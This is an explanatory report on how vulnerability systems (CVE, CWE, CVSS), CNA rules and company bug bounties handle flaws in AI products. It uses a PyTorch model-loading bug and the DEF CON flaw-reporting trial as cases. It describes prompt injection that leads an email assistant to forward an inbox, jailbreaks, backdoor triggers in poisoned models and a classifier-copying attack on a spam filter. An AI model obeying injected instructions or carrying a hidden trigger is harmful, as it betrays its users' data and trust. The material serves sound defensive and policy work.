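# Identifying, classifying and scoring vulnerabilities in AI systems: CVE, CWE, CVSS and AI vulnerability databases

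## What are CVE, CWE and CVSS, and what do they assume?

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) are three public systems that software makers, researchers and defenders use to describe security flaws. CVE gives a flaw a number, CWE names the kind of mistake behind it, and CVSS rates its severity from 0 to 10. All three were developed for conventional software, but researchers now also report flaws in AI products. Some fit the three systems easily. Others lie in behaviour that a model has learned from data, appear only in some runs, and have no patch in the usual sense.

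A vulnerability is a condition in a particular product that an attacker can exploit to break its security. A weakness is a type of mistake in design, code or configuration that can lead to vulnerabilities in many products. For example, copying an input into memory without checking its length is a weakness, and an instance of this in version 3.1 of a mail server is a vulnerability. An attack is an action taken to exploit a vulnerability. Severity is an estimate of how easily an attacker could exploit a vulnerability and how much damage would follow. Risk also depends on whether anyone is attacking and what the machine is used for.

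CVE covers vulnerabilities. According to *CVEs and the NVD Process*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the programme dates from 1999, the non-profit MITRE corporation maintains it, and the US Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, sponsor it. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) do most of the numbering. These organisations are authorised to assign identifiers and publish records, and many are vendors that number the flaws in their own products. CISA (2025) reported more than 460 CNAs. MITRE can act as the CNA of last resort for products that no other CNA covers. A CVE record contains at least an identifier, a description and the affected product.

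MITRE also maintains CWE, the catalogue of weakness types. CVSS belongs to FIRST, an international association of security response teams. FIRST publishes the metrics and the formula but leaves others to score individual flaws. For a long time, analysts at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, did a large part of that scoring. NVD copies each CVE record, typically within an hour of publication, and its analysts then "enrich" it from public sources. They add a CVSS score, a weakness type from a reduced list of CWE entries, and a product name in a standard format, Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), that scanning tools can match against an inventory.

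### One flaw in an AI library

PyTorch is an open-source Python library for building and running neural networks. A trained network consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which people share as files and load with PyTorch's function `torch.load`. The traditional file format can contain instructions to call functions as well as data, so a doctored model file can run an attacker's commands on the machine of whoever opens it. PyTorch's developers offered a setting, `weights_only=True`, meant to restrict loading to harmless content, and their documentation described loading with this setting as safe. Ji'an Zhou found that a file could still achieve remote command execution with the setting switched on, as GitHub's advisory *PyTorch* (2025) explains.

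GitHub, acting as CNA, reserved the identifier CVE-2025-32434 on 8 April 2025 and published the record ten days later. The entries below come from that record (the CVE Program's *PyTorch*, 2025) and from GitHub's advisory. Those that NVD added come from the copy of NVD's data held by GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database.

| Entry | Value | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness type | CWE-502, Deserialization of Untrusted Data | GitHub |
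| Severity, CVSS 4.0 | 9.3, critical | GitHub |
| Severity, CVSS 3.1 | 9.8, critical | NVD |
| Affected versions | all before 2.6.0 | GitHub |
| Product name in the record | vendor "pytorch", product "pytorch" | GitHub |
| CPE product name | vendor "linuxfoundation", product "pytorch" | NVD |
| Package name (purl) | `pkg:pypi/torch` | GitHub, in its advisory |
| Signs of urgency | no known exploitation; attack automatable; total technical impact | CISA |

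Deserialization means turning stored bytes back into live program objects, and doing this with bytes from a stranger is an old mistake that has nothing in particular to do with neural networks. The weakness type therefore fits well. The names are messier. One library appears under two vendors and two product names, and a tool that searches for one of them finds the others only if somebody maintains the links. (A purl, or package URL, identifies a software package by the registry that distributes it, in this case the Python Package Index.)

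The two scores differ partly because the two versions of CVSS use different formulas, but scores also depend on judgement. In January 2026 GitHub published an advisory, *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), about a later flaw in the same loader. A malicious model file corrupts memory when a program loads it, again with `weights_only=True`. That flaw, CVE-2026-24747, has a CVSS 3.1 score of 8.8. Its metrics match the ones behind NVD's 9.8 for the earlier flaw, except that the later score includes a requirement that a user do something. In both cases the attacker's file has to be loaded. Either reading is defensible, since a person might load the file or a service might automatically load whatever customers upload, and the choice changes the score by a full point.

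### What the record takes for granted

The PyTorch record works because the flaw is in an identifiable piece of code, can be reproduced, affects particular versions and can be fixed. GitHub's advisory links to the related commit, a single recorded change to the source code, and lists 38 affected versions, from 1.0.0 to 2.5.1. Loading the same file with the same version in the same environment should give the same result, so a maintainer who receives the report can check it. A company that runs PyTorch can look up its version in the record and see whether it needs to install 2.6.0 or later.

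A reporter can show that a product has a vulnerability only if someone has said, or at least clearly implied, what the product will not allow. Zhou's finding counted because PyTorch's developers had said that `weights_only=True` was safe. Loading an untrusted file with `weights_only=False` is just as dangerous, but according to the advisory, everyone already knew that.

Even ordinary software does not always meet these assumptions. Some bugs appear only when two processes run in a particular order, and some patches are incomplete. Version 2.6.0 fixed the vulnerability Zhou found, but the loader had others. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) refers users to release 2.10.0 for the memory flaw of January 2026. Still, even a bug that depends on timing has a location in the code, and a programmer who finds that location can usually remove the bug. A flaw in a trained model may not have a specific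 location, and finding one does not guarantee that the flaw can be removed.

### Where learned behaviour strains the assumptions

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software around it picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Most products pick the token at random, weighted by those probabilities, which is called sampling. The same question can therefore get a refusal on one run and a full answer on the next, and a true vulnerability report may fail to reproduce. If an attack has a 1 in 50 chance of working on each independent try, a vendor who tests it ten times has about an 82% chance (0.98 to the tenth power) of never seeing it work. The vendor can turn sampling off to make the runs more alike, but then the test covers a configuration that customers may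 not be using.

Adversarial examples, which predate today's chatbots, cause a different problem. An attacker changes an input slightly, for instance by altering a photograph's pixels too little for a person to notice, and an image classifier gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The error is often reproducible, because the same image and weights produce the same output. But it arises from a very large number of weights acting together, none of them wrong individually, so there is no line of code to correct. Developers can retrain the classifier until it handles that photograph correctly, but it may still misclassify others.

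A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The main problem is that a jailbreak may not have a definite fix. The developer can train the model against a particular wording or add a filter, but a paraphrase may still get through. A new version number then shows customers only that the developer changed something, whereas "2.6.0" shows them that the flaw Zhou found is gone. Jailbreaks also may not meet the condition about promises, because it is not obvious that a model's habit of refusing certain requests amounts to a security guarantee.

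Prompt injection is an attack in which a language model follows text supplied as data as though it were an instruction. For example, an attacker can send a message telling an assistant that summarises incoming email to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, and the assistant may comply. The model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's email as one sequence of tokens. Training can teach it to give these different weight but doesn't guarantee that it will, whereas a database can be built to keep commands and data strictly apart. The flaw is hard to assign to one location, since the fault could lie in the model, which followed the instruction, or in the application, which let it send mail unchecked. It is also hard to tie to a version, because the model's supplier can replace the model while the email application keeps its old version number. The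 flaw may then appear or vanish without any change in the application's code.

(Prompt injection and jailbreak are names for attacks, incidentally. A weakness catalogue has to name the mistake that makes an attack possible, which for a learned behaviour is a good deal harder.)

The email case contains two flaws. The model's tendency to obey a stranger's text is a model-level flaw, because it is part of the model's learned behaviour and is present in every application that uses the model. The assistant's ability to forward mail without asking anyone is a system-level flaw, which is a flaw in the software, permissions or data flows around a model. The application's developer can quickly fix the system-level flaw by adding a confirmation step, and the fixed release will have a version number that can go in a CVE record, but the model-level flaw will remain. Zhou's flaw in PyTorch is system-level,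 which largely explains why the three systems handled it so smoothly.

### Who fills in the scores and names

Flaws in AI products differ from flaws that AI tools find in other software, although headlines often combine the two. Flaws found by AI tools have contributed to a steep rise in the number of CVEs. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs*. The tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what his company sees to AI-assisted searching, but far fewer flaws have been traced to an AI tool. VulnCheck credited 1,061 to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026), so "most" is an informed opinion, not a count.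 The totals also depend on how individual CNAs assign identifiers. For example, Linux became a CNA in February 2024 and began assigning them to thousands of bug fixes, according to the research institute Epoch AI (2026). None of these figures shows how many flaws there are in AI products.

The volume of CVEs matters for AI flaws because it has changed who completes the records. NVD's analysts enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April 2026 it would prioritize three groups: vulnerabilities that CISA knows attackers have exploited, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it. NVD still lists all other CVEs but doesn't schedule them for enrichment. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk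 CVEs* (2026) includes operating systems, web browsers and network tools in its list of critical software categories, but not AI models or AI libraries. Flaws in an AI library can still get priority if a federal agency uses the library, or in some cases if a product in a listed category cannot run without it. Users can also request an exception by email.

NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA has already supplied one. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a conference that analysts would still step in where a score seemed not to match the vulnerability. Most new records will therefore lack a second score like the 9.8 that NVD gave the PyTorch flaw. Scores for AI products will depend more on the CNA's judgement, and the CNA may be the company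 that made the product. If that company is not in the programme and the job falls to MITRE, the CVSS and CWE fields may stay empty. MITRE notes that adding this information can be resource-intensive, and that the flaws it handles as CNA of last resort tend to be lower-risk ones in software with limited distribution.

CVE records depend on NVD more for product names than for severity scores. GitHub's record for a PyTorch vulnerability included a severity score and a weakness type from the start, but its CPE name came from NVD. If neither NVD nor the CNA adds a CPE name, a scanner that relies on CPE cannot match the record to a product.

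CISA has responded by asking for better records at the source. Its framework of 22 September 2026 treats the content of CVE records as one of four dimensions of quality, alongside governance, participation and data infrastructure. SC Media (2026) lists the potential measures of content as the percentage of records that meet defined quality criteria and the rate of corrections and updates after publication. CISA attached no targets or deadlines to these measures, as Infosecurity Magazine (2026) points out.

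## Which AI flaws can receive a CVE identifier?

Nobody seems to have doubted that the PyTorch flaw was a vulnerability, but a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) has to decide whether a jailbreak or a poisoned model is one before assigning it an identifier. It does so under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules Version 4.1.0* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025. A newer edition, the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0*, has the same headings for determining vulnerabilities, assigning identifiers and resolving disputes. In version 4.1.0, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD a recommendation and MAY a free choice. Most of the rules that bear on AI are recommendations or free choices, so two CNAs can follow them and still disagree about the same flaw.

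### What counts as a vulnerability

The definition has two parts. Under the first, a vulnerability is an instance of a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means reading something private, changing something that should be off limits, or stopping the product from working. The second covers conditions or behaviours that let someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". Only a semicolon separates the two parts, and it is unclear whether the second restates the first or extends it. This matters for jailbreaks, which may expose no data and damage no system but still break the developer's published usage policy. Whether such a jailbreak qualifies as a vulnerability depends on whether a usage policy is a security policy.

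Several rules narrow the definition. Behaviour with no security impact should not count. A risky setting should not count either if the risk is well known and an authorised user deliberately switched it on, but an insecure default should. A "detection bypass" means getting something past a product that is supposed to catch it, such as a virus scanner. CNAs should not treat a bypass as a vulnerability unless, for example, the supplier explicitly claims that the product detects a specific pattern and it fails to. This rule was presumably written for scanners, but it also fits many AI classifiers and safety filters.

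Two other rules favour AI reports. A CNA must not base its decision solely on the type of technology, and the rule includes artificial intelligence and machine learning among its examples. CNAs should also assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists, so a supplier can't dismiss a model-level flaw merely because nobody knows how to remove it. The CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Session Summaries 2024* (2024) describe the revised rules as technology-neutral. But the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024) add that a CNA still has discretion about which flaws receive identifiers. It can refuse an AI flaw for any reason the rules allow, provided the type of technology isn't the only reason.

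### Who decides, and what a refusal leads to

The CNA whose scope best fits the product gets the first chance to assign an identifier. That CNA is often the supplier, so the company that built an AI product may be the first to judge whether the product has a vulnerability. If a supplier accepts that a vulnerability exists, other CNAs should agree, but this rule doesn't extend to a supplier's denial.

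A reporter has more recourse against a refusal if the flaw is public. If a researcher publishes a flaw in a chatbot and the chatbot's maker, which is a CNA, refuses to assign an identifier or doesn't respond within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation such as Google or Red Hat that oversees a group of CNAs. If the Root finds that there is a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. This should take about six days at most, provided the Root hears of the refusal promptly. If the flaw is private, no such deadlines apply and the only recourse is the dispute procedure. Vendors commonly ask researchers to keep flaws private until a fix is ready, and researchers who agree give up some leverage over the identifier.

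Under the dispute procedure, the parties should first try to settle the matter themselves. The Board approved a revised policy for formal disputes on 2 July 2025, after community members had described the process as a "black box", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2025). A CNA can also leave a contested record in place, mark it "disputed" and explain why. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October show that the Board had not settled how to handle disputes that never end. One suggestion was to have a group with several perspectives make a final decision. Others preferred to show both sides on the record and let users judge.

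If a CNA still can't decide whether a flaw qualifies after a reasonable effort, it should err on the side of assigning an identifier, so that people can refer to the "vulnerability-like" issue by name while they debate it. This may be the most helpful rule for borderline AI flaws, though it doesn't help the reporter if the CNA is sure the flaw doesn't qualify.

### Flaws in hosted models

Many people use AI models only through a website or a programming interface, while the software stays on the supplier's computers. The CVE rules do not exclude such products. If every product in a CVE record exists only as a hosted service, the record must have the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", and it can use dates to identify what was affected.

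CNAs should disclose a vulnerability and assign it a CVE identifier if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the supplier and the CNA needs to act or assess the risk. A serious flaw in a hosted model can therefore merit an identifier even if the supplier has fixed it and customers don't need to do anything. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for 11 December record that Microsoft adopted this practice for its cloud services in June 2024 and that Google later followed. Board members worried that other CNAs might misunderstand what this obliged them to do.

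OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is a CNA with a narrower policy. The policy, which OpenAI (2025) published on 20 November, limits identifiers mostly to software that the company distributes. OpenAI will generally not reserve them for "server-side issues", which would cover much of what can go wrong in a hosted chatbot. The CNA rules let a CNA announce in advance that it won't assign identifiers, but if a flaw is public, the announcement counts as an individual refusal and the decision passes to a Root. A researcher who has published a serious server-side flaw in ChatGPT could therefore try the Root without waiting for OpenAI's answer. However, because OpenAI rules out these identifiers only "generally", the Root might reasonably want to know first whether OpenAI would make an exception.

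### The AI working group and its playbook

The CVE Program has an AI working group to clarify how its rules apply to AI. The programme also published a post that its *CVE Board Meeting Notes* describe as the first in a series on which AI-related vulnerabilities are in scope. In December 2024 a Board member called guardrails for AI assignment urgent, because outside organisations might otherwise shape the scope of CVE for AI. The working group, which then had 30 members, surveyed people on which AI cases they would give a CVE identifier. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for 22 January call the results "surprisingly mixed". The respondents included the group's own members, who presumably know the rules better than most, so the disagreement probably wasn't just due to ignorance. The group was also still working out how to distinguish a model from a system, an architecture and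 a set of parameters. Without those distinctions, people can't easily agree on which product is affected.

The group's post, *CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities*, was published on 18 February 2025 as part of a series meant to explain AI terminology, work through case studies and interpret the CNA rules for AI. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 8 January, the group used a blog because the Board wanted outsiders to see and correct its reasoning before formal guidance came out, so that the guidance would not surprise them. The working group that handles AI entries in CWE commented on the text, and the authors kept collecting comments after publication, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 19 February. Such a post can interpret the rules, but any change to them needs the Board's approval.

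By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. It aims to clarify when flaws should get identifiers, concentrating on deserialization bugs in model loading and on prompt injection. When presenting the draft, the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. The minutes give no figures for this claim, so it is best read as the experience of people who handle reports. The claim also leaves open what a CNA should do with issues that do arise in the models.

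NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software and is a CNA, goes further in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. It proposes asking of any flaw in a model whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help its users find and fix it. NVIDIA answers no to both questions in almost all cases. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model can try to copy it, extract its training data or fool it, so users would learn very little from a record that one particular model is open to such attacks.

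NVIDIA's analogy is SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. The database runs the commands as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed them on. The analogy is only partly convincing, because a web developer can rely on a database to keep commands and data apart but cannot rely on a language model to do the same. NVIDIA also describes CVEs as a way to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", which is stricter than the CNA rules, which do not require a fix. Its complaint about noise is harder to rebut, because an identifier that applied to every language model would not help anyone decide which one to update.

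### Five cases

Unsafe loading of a model file is the easiest case. As with PyTorch, the vulnerability is in a program that has versions and a maintainer. The playbook covers such bugs, and NVIDIA agrees that any identifier belongs to the framework. The doctored file doesn't get its own identifier, because CNAs must not treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability. The main remaining judgement is how clearly the developer warned users about a risky option and whether users had to switch it on.

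Prompt injection that leaks a user's data usually qualifies too, because the loss of confidentiality is clear. GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, has a CVE record for a prompt injection in its own product. The copy in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists the affected versions as 16.0 up to, but not including, 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 in their respective series. GitLab customers can use that list just as PyTorch users would. The right approach is less obvious when the application's developer and the model's supplier blame each other. Much depends on whether the application could have used the model safely, for instance with a confirmation step. The answer also affects how many identifiers a CNA assigns. If the assistant exists only as a hosted service, whether the flaw gets an identifier may depend on the supplier's policy.

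The rules are least helpful for jailbreaks that produce forbidden text. Suppose a user persuades a chatbot to write instructions for picking a lock. The user has gained no access to anyone's data or machine, and the chatbot still works, so there is no vulnerability under the first part of the definition. The second part might apply if the developer's promise that the model will refuse such requests counts as a security policy, and the rules expressly let the CNA judge whether someone has violated a policy or claim. OpenAI's CVE policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and directs such reports to separate safety channels. Excluding jailbreaks seems to be the better reading when the only result is text, but it works less well when a jailbreak is one step in a larger attack. If the same trick made an assistant reveal another customer's files, the harm would be to confidentiality,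 and calling it a jailbreak shouldn't disqualify the report.

The detection-bypass rule creates an odd exception. If a company sells a filter with the explicit claim that it blocks a particular jailbreak pattern, and that pattern gets through, the filter arguably has a vulnerability, even though the model behind it, which the same prompt also jailbreaks, does not. Marketing a product as "safe AI" would be too general a claim to trigger the exception.

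An attacker can poison an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, by planting bad examples in its training data. A poisoned image classifier might work normally until an image contains a hidden trigger, such as a small yellow square, and then mislabel whatever is next to it. CNAs may treat a product that someone has modified to be malicious as a vulnerability. NVIDIA says poisoning is the only case in which an identifier for a model could make sense, because the poisoned weights are a distinct file that people can track, but it thinks checking where data and models come from is often the better remedy.

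Whether a poisoned model can receive an identifier depends partly on how it was poisoned. If an attacker replaces a respected developer's weights with a backdoored copy, the case resembles an ordinary compromised software package, and a CNA has good grounds to assign an identifier. If the attacker builds a malicious model from scratch and uploads it under a new name, it looks more like malware, which must not get an identifier. The hardest case is when an honest developer unknowingly trains on poisoned web pages. Nobody has modified the released product, but it contained the backdoor from the start and an attacker can still exploit it. A CNA could reasonably decide that the hidden trigger meets the general definition and ignore the rule about modified products. It could also ask for evidence that the trigger harms security in actual use, because a mislabelled holiday photo is a much weaker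 case than a mislabelled intruder on a security camera.

A biased classifier, such as a recruitment tool that ranks equally qualified women below men, can do serious harm, but it doesn't fit the CVE definition of a vulnerability because it gives its unfair rankings in normal use, without an attacker exploiting anything. One rule allows CNAs to recognise new vulnerabilities as a result of "sociotechnical" changes over time, but it still concerns security, since its examples are encryption that faster computers have made breakable and changing attitudes to unencrypted protocols. Bias could become a security problem if someone learned to exploit it. For example, if a bank's fraud detector rarely flags accounts held by pensioners, a thief might open accounts with pensioners' details to avoid being caught. Even then, a CNA would probably treat this as a detection bypass and refuse it an identifier,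 unless the supplier had claimed to catch that specific pattern.

### Do models need a regime of their own?

In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* (2023), CISA's Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring argued that AI is a type of software system and that the usual security practices, including CVE identifiers, apply to it. On this view, a separate regime would be a mistake because defenders already have tools and staff that work with CVE records, and an AI product contains a lot of ordinary code that would need those records anyway. The CNA rules' ban on deciding by type of technology reflects much the same view. Lai and Spring did accept that some problems, such as adversarial examples, would remain after developers adopted the standard practices.

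Before he joined CISA, Spring looked at those problems more closely in *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2020), written with April Galyardt, Allen Householder and Nathan VanHoudnos. The paper is a thought experiment about what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. It follows flaws in both learning algorithms and individual trained models through six stages of vulnerability management: discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response. Spring and his coauthors found no clear line of communication between the academics who study flaws in algorithms and the people who run systems built on them, and they thought identifiers might help to create one.

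Adversarial examples show why the later stages would be difficult. Nearly any image classifier trained by standard methods is vulnerable to them, so a coordinator who received a report about this general weakness would have no single supplier to notify. A report about one trained model would be easier to route, but the supplier might not have a complete fix. A CNA could still assign an identifier, but it would be less useful to the people who look it up than an identifier for a PyTorch flaw is to PyTorch's users.

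An early example of such a flaw is CVE-2019-20634, in Email Protection, a product of the security company Proofpoint. The product used machine learning to score incoming messages and included the scores in the message headers. Will Pearce and Nick Landers collected enough scores to train a copy of the classifier, then studied the copy to learn how to write messages that the real classifier would score favourably. An attacker could use this to deliver malicious mail. The CVE record describes the affected product as Email Protection through 8 September 2019, with a date instead of the usual version number.

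The record is a precedent for giving an identifier to an attack on learned behaviour, but only a limited one for model-level flaws. The attack began with a system-level flaw, the scores in the headers, which Proofpoint could remove without changing the model. NVIDIA likewise blames copying attacks in general on applications that reveal too much of a model's output. Without the leaked scores, the remaining flaw is that the spam filter lets through cleverly worded spam. Under version 4.1.0 of the CNA rules, that is a detection bypass, which CNAs should normally refuse. A CNA that received the same report today could assign an identifier to the leaked scores but not to the evasion. The 2019 identifier remains valid because changes to the rules do not apply to existing records.

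## Who accepts reports of AI flaws that fall outside CVE?

A researcher whose jailbreak doesn't qualify for a CVE identifier can still report it to the company that made the model. Many software companies run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reports, or publish an address for unpaid reports, but some AI companies do neither. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies that 264 AI companies had published by August 2025 and found that 36% of the companies had no public reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

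Among policies that mentioned AI flaws, acceptance depended heavily on the type of flaw. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Ten of 14 accepted reports of prompt injection, but only 3 of 11 accepted reports of jailbreaks. One in seven accepted reports of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

### What four large developers pay for

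Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all pay for reports of some attacks that make a model act against someone other than the person typing. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) noted that Microsoft excluded prompt injection unless it gave access to other users' privileged information. By August 2025, Microsoft's policy also covered adversarial examples that reliably produce a highly unexpected output. Of the companies Piao and colleagues followed, Microsoft changed its AI rules most often, mostly to adjust how it evaluated reports and what it paid for them.

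Google launched a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program on 6 October 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we’re securing the AI frontier*). SecurityWeek reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues were outside its scope. However, when Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked Google's form in January 2026 for *FLARE-AI*, they found that three of its four categories of prompt attack were in scope and that Google sent content violations to separate channels. The two accounts can both be true if Google excludes only attacks that do nothing except produce objectionable text. Google told researchers that a reward programme was the wrong format for content problems, though it still wanted to hear about them.

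OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for problems that may not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. It pays for reports that an attacker's text can hijack a user's agent (an AI product that takes actions such as browsing the web) and make it leak the user's data or do something harmful. The attack must work at least half the time, so one that works one time in ten would not qualify, even if the attacker could repeat it in ten emails. OpenAI also pays for reports of outputs that reveal proprietary information about its models' reasoning and of ways to evade account bans.

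OpenAI's CVE policy sends jailbreaks to its safety channels, but its public safety bounty doesn't accept them. OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks, which researchers can apply to join. Anyone else with a jailbreak can use a general form for reporting content. According to Piao and colleagues, Anthropic invites reports on any "model safety concerns" in its model Claude. It has a form for security vulnerabilities and a separate bounty for model safety. Jailbreaks presumably belong in the bounty, but only invited researchers can take part in it.

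In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a review of the first year of its earlier programme, Google explained why it excluded jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who wrote it, so its impact is hard to assess. Google rewards the first person to report a bug, and it is hard to decide when two jailbreaks are the same. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, which would make it impossible to fix them all. Google acknowledged that jailbreaks do real harm and said that researchers had consistently asked it to include them.

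The argument about a user's own session works well for rude language but less well for instructions that help someone hurt other people. OpenAI's private campaigns on biological risks suggest that the company sees this difference. The argument about duplicates mostly concerns who should get the money, and doesn't explain why a company wouldn't want the report.

Companies also exclude some reports because the model is behaving as expected. In the policies that Piao and colleagues read, seven companies gave this reason, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact and five cited poor reproducibility. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded harmful uses of an AI product that were already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer available online. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that produce only information easily found with a search engine. This seems reasonable for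 the lock-picking instructions in the earlier example, although a model might still make scattered information much easier to use.

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They found that most of the incidents concerned content safety, while the policies focused on technical vulnerabilities. The database takes submissions from journalists and the public, so it probably over-represents newsworthy failures. Even so, a company that accepts only reports of technical vulnerabilities will miss many of the failures people complain about.

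### Reporting flaws instead of vulnerabilities

Cattell and colleagues proposed a broader category, the flaw, which they define as any unexpected model behaviour that falls outside the developer's stated intent and scope. The developer states these in a model card, a document that describes the model's purpose and known limits. The same behaviour can therefore be a flaw in one model but not in another. A successful prompt injection isn't a flaw in a bare language model if the developer warned that it has no protection against such attacks, but a chatbot has a flaw if hate speech gets past a filter that its documentation says will block it. The biased recruitment tool that CVE could not accommodate would also have a flaw if its developer had claimed that it treated men and women equally.

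Everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, so one bad output usually proves little. Users of a spam filter know it will miss the occasional message, and a report of one missed message is not much use to the filter's developer. A report of a simple way to get any message past the filter is more useful. Some outputs are so unacceptable that a single example is enough, and Cattell and colleagues propose deciding case by case when that applies.

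Under this proposal, a reporter submits sample inputs and outputs and explains how they contradict the model card. The developer checks whether the samples support the claim and whether the behaviour does contradict the model card. If the developer rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel. This could help in disputes about bias, where the reporter may have picked unrepresentative examples and the developer may hold confidential data that would show this. The panel could examine that data without sharing it with the reporter.

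One weakness is that a developer can avoid having flaws by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues contrast the extensive model card for Meta's Llama 2 with the sparse one for a model from the French company Mistral, which intended it as a component for other people's systems. Their partial remedy is a "common use" clause, which brings a purpose into scope once enough people use the model for it, even if the developer never mentioned it. They don't say how many people would be enough.

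Longpre and colleagues define a flaw in a way that is closer to the second part of CVE's definition, but the violated policy can concern safety or other undesirable effects as well as security. A jailbreak that violates a developer's usage policy therefore counts as a flaw, whether or not that policy is a security policy. The definition draws partly on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), in which Longpre and others argued that AI flaw reporting was neither streamlined nor interoperable, so a researcher who had reported a flaw to one company had to start the process again to report it to another.

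*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends standard report templates, rules of engagement for testers and centres that would forward reports to subscribers by tag, so that Meta, for example, could receive everything tagged "Llama 3.3". It also calls for a safe harbour, a promise of legal protection for researchers who test in good faith. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of those that did not.

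### A trial at DEF CON

Flaw reporting got a large public trial in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, screened for harmful prompts and responses. Participants had to show that a flaw was important, support it with evidence and explain how it contradicted the documentation, which the organisers had deliberately filled with claims no model could meet. They submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

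One participant, whom McGregor and colleagues call "the security engineer", submitted single prompts that got harmful text out of OLMo, and he and the developer disagreed about what he had found. In ordinary software, a working attack is good evidence of a vulnerability. But the panel judging the reports refused to accept his prompts as flaws, because a single success might reveal a systematic problem or might be one of the failures to expect from any language model. McGregor and colleagues agreed that such examples were analogous to vulnerabilities, but said the examples did not show a violation of the documentation.

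The security engineer was frustrated, and the panel compromised by paying $50 for interesting single prompts while keeping $500 awards for systematic failures. Participants then submitted so many jailbreaks that the panel stopped the $50 payments at the end of the first day, which frustrated him again. After several discussions with the panel, he showed more general ways around WildGuard and left with $2,350. His case turned out well partly because the panel was in the room and willing to talk. He had no independent panel to appeal to, since the judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, though volunteers helped participants argue their case.

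Some of the trouble came from the software around OLMo. While processing reports, the judges discovered that when WildGuard detected a harmful request, the software prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the request outright. OLMo could fail to follow that instruction, so what looked like a model-level flaw was partly a system-level flaw. Participants had no way of seeing this. McGregor and colleagues concluded that developers should document the performance of the whole system.

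Another participant noticed that the model card seemed to support every common use, including legal advice. OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented, and the panel changed the model card in response to rule that use out. McGregor and colleagues consider this a real safety gain, and cite two incidents in which lawyers submitted court documents containing cases that a chatbot had made up. But the model hadn't changed, so a lawyer who never reads the model card could still make the same mistake, even though the behaviour would no longer count as a flaw. This is a serious limitation of judging models only against their documentation.

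The experiment shows that people used to hunting vulnerabilities can learn to produce this kind of evidence, at least with help. The organisers effectively ran a help desk and gave participants a lot of individual feedback. McGregor and colleagues recommend report templates, public examples of successful reports and a way for participants to label outputs, for example as safe or unsafe. They also warn that a developer may need outside experts, such as chemists or lawyers, to judge reports, and suggest that a developer without access to them should consider prohibiting the use in question.

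### One report for many recipients

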